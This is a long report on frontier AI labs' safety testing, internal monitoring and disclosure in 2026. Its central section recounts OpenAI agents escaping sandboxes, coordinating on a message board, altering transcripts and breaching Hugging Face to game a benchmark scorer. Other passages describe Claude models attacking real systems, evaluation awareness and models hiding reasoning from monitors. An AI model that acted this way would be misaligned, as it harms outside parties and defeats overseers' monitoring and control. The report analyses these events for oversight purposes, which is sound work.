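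Ziosi and colleagues describe the same weakness in existing practice. Evaluators may underestimate a model's abilities because they give it fewer attempts, less inference compute or worse tools than its later users will. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. A careful test report therefore gives the number of attempts, the tools, the compute budget and the dates of access. Without these details, a low score is weak evidence of safety.

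Preparing a safe place to run the tests also takes time. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems because a test environment was misconfigured.

However, some evidence suggests that part of safety testing can scale with compute. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met the goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, and the comparison covered only safeguards against biological weapons. Still, a system like this lets a lab add testing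 capacity without hiring hundreds of people.

### Interpreting the results

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats a safety evaluation as a scientific experiment and asks what it measured and which claims the measurement supports. A model that answers hard questions about viruses has shown knowledge, but finding out whether it would help a novice make a weapon takes slower and more expensive studies with people. Ziosi and colleagues likewise stress that capability tests show what a model can do, not the risk it poses. They also report that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the results, and that most tests examine one model alone, although labs increasingly run agents together.

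The survey sorts such problems by cause. Some exist because experts don't agree on a method, some because AI fits badly with established risk management, and some because organisations fail to do what everyone agrees they should. None of the three problems it lists for developers' own testing is of the last kind. More staff and longer testing windows would therefore help less than one might hope, because parts of the job have no agreed method yet. The survey identifies gaps in testing but does not measure whether testing is falling further behind.

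Test results are even harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. Lawrence Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat and notice when someone is evaluating them, so evaluators have to guess how the models would behave unobserved. Anthropic's own measurements support this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs of test awareness in its audits. An AI judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

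This is the best supported of the article's claims. According to the post, Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, or in which direction. The audit would be too optimistic if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but the 43% figure hardly matters if the model behaves the same either way. To complete this step, a lab needs to report both how often its model notices tests and how that affects its behaviour.

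Labs also publish less about safety tests than about capability tests. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, an opinion piece by an AI governance adviser, cites two findings from Stanford University's annual AI Index for 2026. Reporting on responsible AI benchmarks remains sparse compared with reporting on capability benchmarks, and documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Sparse reporting does not prove sparse testing, because a lab can test without publishing the results. The 55% rise in incidents is weak evidence about frontier labs, because the count covers AI of all kinds and would also rise with wider use and better record-keeping.

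### Deciding on release

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision. An internal advisory group at OpenAI reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to leadership. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how much risk other developers already create.

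Competition can lower the safety standard for releasing a model as well as shorten the time for testing it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

The clearest sign that safety tests don't affect release decisions is a release date that never moves, whatever the tests show. Some dates have moved recently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on November 30. The delay is six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it in January if it is not satisfied with its progress, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Delaying general release does not by itself limit what a company's own staff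 and agents do with a model.

OpenAI's experience with its Astra model suggests how long a sound decision can take. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on September 1, after more evaluations, that Astra had reached that level. The firm answer took another 25 days even though OpenAI had complete access to its own model. An outside evaluator with only a few days might have had time to reach only the first, inconclusive result.

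### When the policies require testing

Frontier safety policies are supposed to stop labs from timing tests to suit themselves. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each new release. The company must produce a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It must also produce one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. Because the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, a slow determination delays the analysis.

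OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to specific events rather than a fixed schedule. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents it uses only internally if they are a substantial advance. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted by METR, required a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and another when a later version had meaningful new capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes that version as an improvement but criticises it for still depending on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

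None of these timing rules is tied to growth in compute, though Anthropic once had one that was. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, required comprehensive testing once a model was four times ahead of the last one tested in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra compute. Six months of accumulated improvements to a model after its main training also triggered testing. METR's comparison includes another example from Naver, a South Korean internet company, which planned to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had grown sixfold, and regarded compute as one possible indicator of performance.

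Anthropic's old compute rule would have brought testing forward automatically if progress sped up, which a fixed interval of three to six months does not do. A footnote in the company's current policy describes, purely as an example, an ordinary year in which compute triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. At that rate, a model reaches the old rule's fourfold mark after about 7.6 months (12 × ln 4 / ln 9), so the six-month rule would have applied first. If the pace of progress doubles, the yearly gain is 81-fold and a model reaches the mark after 3.8 months.

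Such a rule would need to account for better methods, since a trigger based on raw training compute would have missed Anthropic's recent acceleration. But effective compute, which adjusts for them, is harder to measure and leaves more to the lab's judgement.

Testing more often can also make each test worse. Anthropic's policy originally required tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The change was reasonable, but it meant that models could improve more between tests. Keeping the shorter interval would have required more testing capacity.

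### Testing before release, during training and afterwards

Some evaluators think that outside testing just before release comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. METR similarly says that training may be the only time when people can detect and correct models that deceive their developers.

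OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards and looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs. The company now requires stronger evidence of this kind throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company concedes that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

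Testing during training has limits too. Later training can change what a model does, so evaluators have to repeat their work. Outside evaluators would also need deeper access, which labs worry could expose their secrets. Lawrence Chan also warns that testing earlier does not solve the problem of how to securely contain a system much smarter than its builders.

The two sides are partly concerned with different dangers. Most of the risk of criminals using a model begins at release, and evaluators need to test the finished model together with the safeguards that ship with it. The risk from the model's own behaviour inside the lab may begin months before a pre-release test. A lab that faces both dangers therefore needs earlier tests as well as tests of the finished model. Ziosi and colleagues add that many harms appear only once other companies have built a model into their products, so testing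 before release cannot find every problem.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to keep monitoring their models after release. But Ziosi and colleagues find that developers disclose little about how people use their models, and that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports.

Each additional round of testing also needs capacity. In the earlier example, an evaluator sharing a connection with three others needed 16.7 days to test one version of a model. Testing three intermediate versions and the finished one would take about 67 days, so unless labs expand access, evaluators will test each version less thoroughly.

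## Checking security and monitoring inside the lab

Each extra round of testing puts more agents to work inside the lab, with software tools, hard goals and often without the safeguards that customers' versions have. A lab therefore has to watch its tests as well as run them, and the same goes for its other internal uses. A reviewer can learn a good deal from five questions:

- Which internal uses does the lab log, and can an agent alter the log?
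- Which of them does a person or a program watch while they run?
- Who receives an alert?
- How quickly must that person act, and what happens if nobody does?
- Who can shut a run down, and who can restart it?

Security and monitoring may differ between parts of one company. In July 2026 OpenAI was monitoring most use of its internal coding agents, but it was not monitoring the test from which other agents attacked an outside company.

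### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each of its 898 tasks asks an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other. Some got out, and over three days in July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the warning signs back to the spring:

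| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service. More notes follow, and the service becomes an improvised message board. |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service. |
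| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and the board, and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the service. Responders find the takeover and start repairs. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
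| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party. |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI starts an investigation. |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and then the public. |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the alert that led to discovery. The most instructive entry is the June 27 alert, which came a day after the agents took over the shared service and two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so detection was quick enough. The staff who responded also understood roughly what they had found, but they let the run continue, even though a team at the company had seen the same message board a month earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

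The July 5 response failed in a different way. Responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the incident response leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered, even though other staff had come across the board twice. Tests resumed two days after the takeover was discovered, and about a day later agents were back on the internet.

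OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They had gone from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

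The agents also kept attacking OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the monitoring system would keep working if attackers took over the systems it monitors.

OpenAI judged its own conduct slightly differently in two documents published the same day. In the technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it uses "should" instead of "could". The blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out the difference and argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents. "Should" fits the June 27 entry better, because the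 alarm had gone off and people had investigated it.

### How many agents took part, and what they were after

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of the incident's scale. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them on contract. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents later joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

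Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. There were 198 tasks, 22% of the 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents had already found a shortcut for producing the flags. But they had read about the benchmark and believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so hundreds of them looked for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

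The agents also divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could teach the group something useful. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

### Which safeguards were off

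For its customers, OpenAI uses classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests and standing instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds. In its coding product, a second model can also review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI left all of these safeguards off for ExploitGym. It had a good reason to leave off the classifiers, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a model that refuses to attack anything gets a low score however capable it is.

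That reason doesn't extend to monitoring, since a program can read an agent's work without changing the score. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes an earlier version that reviewed tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes. By July OpenAI was also monitoring many of its frontier training runs this way, but not the evaluations involved in the attack, in which agents had orders to break into software. The company says it had focused more on coding use than on research workloads. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

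OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the test is favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying this incident. Nobody outside the company has checked the estimate. A day's warning also wouldn't have helped if staff had responded as they did in June, when they had fourteen days' warning.

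### What the outside investigators could and couldn't establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their study to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the earlier warning signs in training and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and OpenAI's response and planned repairs. The report therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did but little about the company's monitoring, and the public has only OpenAI's own account of the missed alerts.

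OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed the investigators to print only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. The investigators say these limits left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators value at around $400,000.

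The investigators' most serious problem was the volume of material. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged three million tokens, for example, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 195,000 hours to read all 3.9 billion, or almost a century of full-time work. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One analysis failed to make clear that an attacking agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

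The transcripts were not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had made the record show a different command or result from the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the steps the agent took to set up the alteration remained visible. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs. A reviewer would want to know which logs an agent could reach, and whether the lab keeps a copy that agents couldn't reach.

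### A warning about AI, or bad security engineering?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody ordered. In Booth's article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked what to expect from much more powerful models if a lab can't contain this one. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, complains that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied.

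Many security specialists saw a more familiar kind of security failure. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI took a model trained to find vulnerabilities, told it to be persistent and put it in an environment that nobody had designed to hold hostile code. All the agents could reach one shared service, and many used the same login. Sandbox engineers have long assumed that a sandbox will eventually fail, so they add further barriers and alarms. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that nuclear operators often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more of the blame on how staff handled the alerts.

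Horatau's account explains well how the agents got out and why they stayed out for so long, but it is weaker on why hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that fed into the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them. It also found agents taking orders from one another, including one that hesitated to harm real systems but went ahead after another posted "GO" on the board. Better containment would not have removed those habits. But when OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, so the model's behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI had set it up.

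The disagreement affects how far to trust a repaired sandbox. If poor engineering were the only cause, repairs should mostly end escapes, but so far they haven't. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* describes a separate internal model, which OpenAI took out of use and brought back with a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. California's attorney general alleges at least 80 escapes in a lawsuit against the company. OpenAI's anonymous employee told Booth that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". That favours planning for further escapes, as Horatau's trade has always recommended.

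### Did speed cause it?

The agents moved quickly once they were inside Hugging Face, but OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. A lab growing half as fast would still have had no monitors on its evaluations, and its on-call staff would still have thought a real intrusion could be left running, so speed explains little about that decision.

Compute did contribute more directly in two ways. OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than any customer gets, and agents with more room were more likely to find and use the board. The number of agents also mattered. If only a few agents in a hundred look for a way to cheat, a run of a hundred agents produces a few isolated attempts, while a run of tens of thousands produces many cheating agents that can share discoveries. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that even a single long-running agent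 of similar ability probably could not have reached.

Growth over time may also have played a part. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat when it set them up, and the models then turned out to be better at attacking than the controls were designed to handle. This is what one would expect if security lags. It is harder to say whether the company was also in a hurry. Resuming the tests two days after finding an administrator-level takeover looks hasty, but OpenAI is still reviewing the practices behind its response, and the outside investigators were not allowed to examine them.

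### What OpenAI changed

In August OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring mandatory for all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. Staff should hear about worrying activity within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging it. After the most serious alerts, they must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Making a pause the default matters more than the deadline, because on June 27 the responders confirmed that the activity was real and let it continue, which the new rule would forbid for an alert of that severity.

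OpenAI also built a faster way to stop its models. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research workloads and cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself fails. OpenAI writes that the system connects every research workload that runs a model. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the stop-on-failure mechanism covers all work on frontier models and that OpenAI is still extending it to other research. A reviewer should establish which workloads are connected to the system and which also stop if it fails, because the trouble in July came from a gap in coverage.

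The deadlines add up to roughly an hour from a monitor's first flag to a complete stop, if everyone meets them. The agents took up to 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a stop that fast might have prevented most of the damage.

By November, OpenAI had automated part of its response. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the company's statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, which says OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff. OpenAI also tests whether its monitors can detect a model's unsafe actions before employees can use that model outside the research environment. In the September escape, monitors detected the problem, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until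 October 1. That is a much better response than July's, though again OpenAI is the only source for it.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem that summer. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models attacked real companies' systems while running without the monitoring and classifiers that public versions have. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all the cases came from evaluations built by one outside partner. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had connected it to the internet by mistake.

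In a severity assessment published in September, Anthropic stressed that each case involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide its actions. But the mistaken setup does not fully excuse the model. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

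Anthropic had logged extensively, keeping hundreds of millions of transcripts that a program could search once someone knew what to look for. Such searches help count past incidents but can't stop one in progress. Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors test runs live. When it detects that a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly gained internet access, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping these attempts therefore doesn't depend on how quickly someone responds to the alert.

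Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers milder behaviour across a wider range of work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required payment or a token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and these cases much less severe than the earlier attacks. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

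The two companies' arrangements compare as follows:

| Question | OpenAI's cyber tests, July 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic's tests, after the summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the lab watch live? | Network and login activity, but not the agents' reasoning | All internal uses with tools | Attempts to escape a test or reach the internet |
| Who gets the alert? | On-call security staff | Security and research staff, at any hour | A person, after the block |
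| How fast is the response? | Left to staff judgement | Up to 30 minutes to notify, then 30 to clear or pause | Immediate |
| What stops the run? | A staff decision | Staff, or an automatic pause if a model reaches the internet | The classifier |

The table covers only two labs, and both published most of these facts themselves. A lab that did not disclose its incidents would look better in such a comparison, so the number of disclosed incidents is a poor guide to which lab is safest.

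### Do labs often leave internal safeguards off?

At a briefing in Washington on September 29, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the labs have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but did not tie it to a specific one.

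OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted doing this in the tests that went wrong. But those were cybersecurity evaluations, where labs switch safeguards off on purpose, so they are weak evidence about the rest of a lab's internal use. OpenAI, for instance, already monitored its coding agents extensively before the attack. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that in mid-2026 two leading labs ran some of their most dangerous tests with less protection than they gave ordinary customers. Nobody has published a count of how often labs do this. If OpenAI's November statement is accurate, the accusation no longer applies to its monitoring of agents with tools.

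A reviewer can find out where a lab's safeguards are active by asking for a list of every environment in which models use tools. The list would show which safeguards are on in each environment and give a reason for each one that is off.

### Whether automated monitoring can keep up

The lag formula might not apply to automated monitors, since a lab can add them as fast as it adds agents. On their last visit to OpenAI, the investigators could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, AI analysts could read the 3.9 billion tokens in the earlier illustration in about ten minutes.

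The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages of findings, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered. Three people had to decide which findings to believe, and Wijk and colleagues say that in practice they had to defer substantially to the AI analysts. Alan Chan called the tools "super, super unreliable".

In everyday monitoring the same bottleneck appears at the alerts:

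staff hours per day = runs per day × share flagged × hours per alert

As a made-up example, suppose a lab has one million agent runs a day, its monitors flag one in a thousand, and a person needs half an hour to handle each alert. The alerts take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If the number of runs triples in a year and nothing else changes, the lab needs about 188 people. To manage with the original 63, it would have to cut the share of runs it flags by two-thirds each year that runs triple, without missing more of the real cases. Even if automated monitors read every run, the lag formula still applies to the people who answer the alerts.

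False alarms make this worse. If only one of a thousand daily alerts is real, responders will be right 99.9% of the time when they dismiss one, and they may get into the habit of dismissing them. A rule to pause when in doubt would also interrupt a lot of legitimate research, which would give the lab a reason to make its monitors less sensitive. A reviewer should ask how many alerts staff receive, how many prove real, and whether anyone has recently raised the alert threshold and why.

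With automatic pauses, people no longer have to make the most urgent decision, but someone still has to decide when to restart, and to do that they need to understand what went wrong. OpenAI's responders stopped the agents' first takeover on July 5 and allowed the agents back two days later without having understood the message board. More monitoring compute would not have made up for that, although AI analysts might have helped people find the explanation sooner. In August the company promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

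Monitors that read the chain of thought also depend on models continuing to write down what they are doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning. In July the agents plotted openly and at length to deceive the scorer, and one wondered whether anyone was logging its thoughts. Agents that expect a monitor to read their reasoning may be less open. A monitor built on the same model as the agents could also share their blind spots, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did when it read the transcripts.

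A lab can test most of this by staging an incident. Its security team plants a harmless imitation of an escape in an ordinary test run, without warning the people on call, and records when the monitor flags it, when someone responds, when the run stops and who approves the restart. A reviewer can ask for these records from several drills, including some at night and some in environments that the lab considers low-risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to spread through its systems, and that time will probably shrink as models improve.

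## Checking what the public and governments know

A lab's staff can learn a lot from a staged escape, but outsiders hear about it only if the lab tells them. Public understanding can fall behind in three ways. A lab can have models that nobody else can use. It can know things about those models that it doesn't publish. And citizens and officials can miss what it does publish, or understand it but have no way to respond.

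### Models that only the labs can use

Unreleased models were behind some of the most striking AI results and failures of 2026, including the Riemann proof and most of the attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios article, is based on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest internal models, which have been difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitors. Some people in these debates want to keep future frontier models internal, and others want to stop training new ones.

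The article is good evidence that this argument is happening, because it draws on two dozen sources, a lot for a news report, and both companies answered on the record without disputing the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned a recent model whose initial training the company had delayed to improve security. Six days later, Anthropic announced its pause in general releases.

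Mills's article is much better evidence that some people hold this view than that the view is common. Some of the sources work outside the companies, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. If the two companies employed 10,000 people (an invented round number), 25 sources would equal 0.25% of that total. Readers also can't tell whether each source saw the test results or whether several heard about them from the same colleague. Mills gives no failure rates, so the technical claims are hard to check. The claim about hidden reasoning would be the easiest to follow up, because a lab could count how often its monitors find such cases and publish the figure. The headline calls the models "too powerful to ever release", but some insiders quoted in the article think the problem is fixable.

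People inside the labs also use far more compute than ordinary customers, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares one Anthropic research run, which produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, with a $200-a-month consumer plan. By an outside estimate, that plan allows about $2,500 of use a month at list prices. At $40 per million tokens, this comes to roughly 3 million tokens in 36 hours, or a tenth of the research run. These figures are rough, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what the run cost. They also make the compute gap look harder to close than it is, because any company could buy 31 million tokens from the best public model for about $1,250, though it couldn't buy access to the unreleased model.

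That gap widens the longer a lab uses a model before releasing it and the faster its models improve in the meantime. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, a six-month delay means the public's models can manage tasks about a third as long as the lab's own can. At the older rate of 3.3-fold a year, the fraction would be a little over half.

The gap also widens when a lab holds a model back for safety. If internal progress continued at the tenfold rate during Anthropic's six-week pause, the pause alone would widen the gap by about 30%. The pause may well be justified, but the wider gap makes it more important for the lab to tell outsiders about the models it is holding back.

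### What labs publish and what they leave out

Labs have disclosed a good deal in 2026, much of it in response to particular events. The table lists some of the main disclosures and the information outsiders still lack.

| Subject | What labs have disclosed | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models | Anthropic publishes Risk Reports and let METR publish an estimate of how much faster its models are improving. OpenAI has described research models it did not release. | Most of METR's best evidence, which Anthropic redacted |
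| Compute | Z.ai and MiniMax gave the share of their research compute spending that went to final training runs. | The compute behind most frontier training runs, and the split between safety and capability research |
| Incidents | OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic described attacks and milder rule-breaking by Claude during tests and internal use. | An outside check of how OpenAI handled its alerts, and a count of tests run with safeguards off |

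Incidents have produced the most detailed accounts, perhaps partly because an attack on another company is hard to keep quiet. Outsiders don't notice when a lab moves chips from one use to another, so disclosure of compute depends more on the lab's willingness or a legal duty.

The US government often knows no more about frontier AI labs than the public does. The think tank IFP describes a wide information gap between the labs and the government. Companies keep much of what they know secret from competitors, and officials get infrequent briefings that tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to it.

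The US government has also stopped publishing some of what it knows. Its main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It used to publish model assessments, including one comparing models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped this in June 2026. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication continue because it helps other researchers and evaluators.

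The letter also describes an executive order from earlier that month, which required security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A detailed report on how a model attacks software could help attackers, which is a reasonable argument for some secrecy. But that doesn't explain why CAISI would have to stop publishing its other assessments. The administration's April budget request included $5 million for CAISI's "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models", according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

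### What the public thinks of the pace

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 24–28 survey of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. The center drew participants at random from a standing national panel, and the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. Asked about the development of AI technology in the US, 64% said it was too fast and 8% too slow. Another 27% said it was about right, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

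Other polls found much the same, though their wording and samples differ:

- In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey from February, 63% of adults said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Another 16% were not sure.
- YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast in a poll on May 9–11. When it asked a similar question about three weeks later, majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans again said AI was advancing too quickly.
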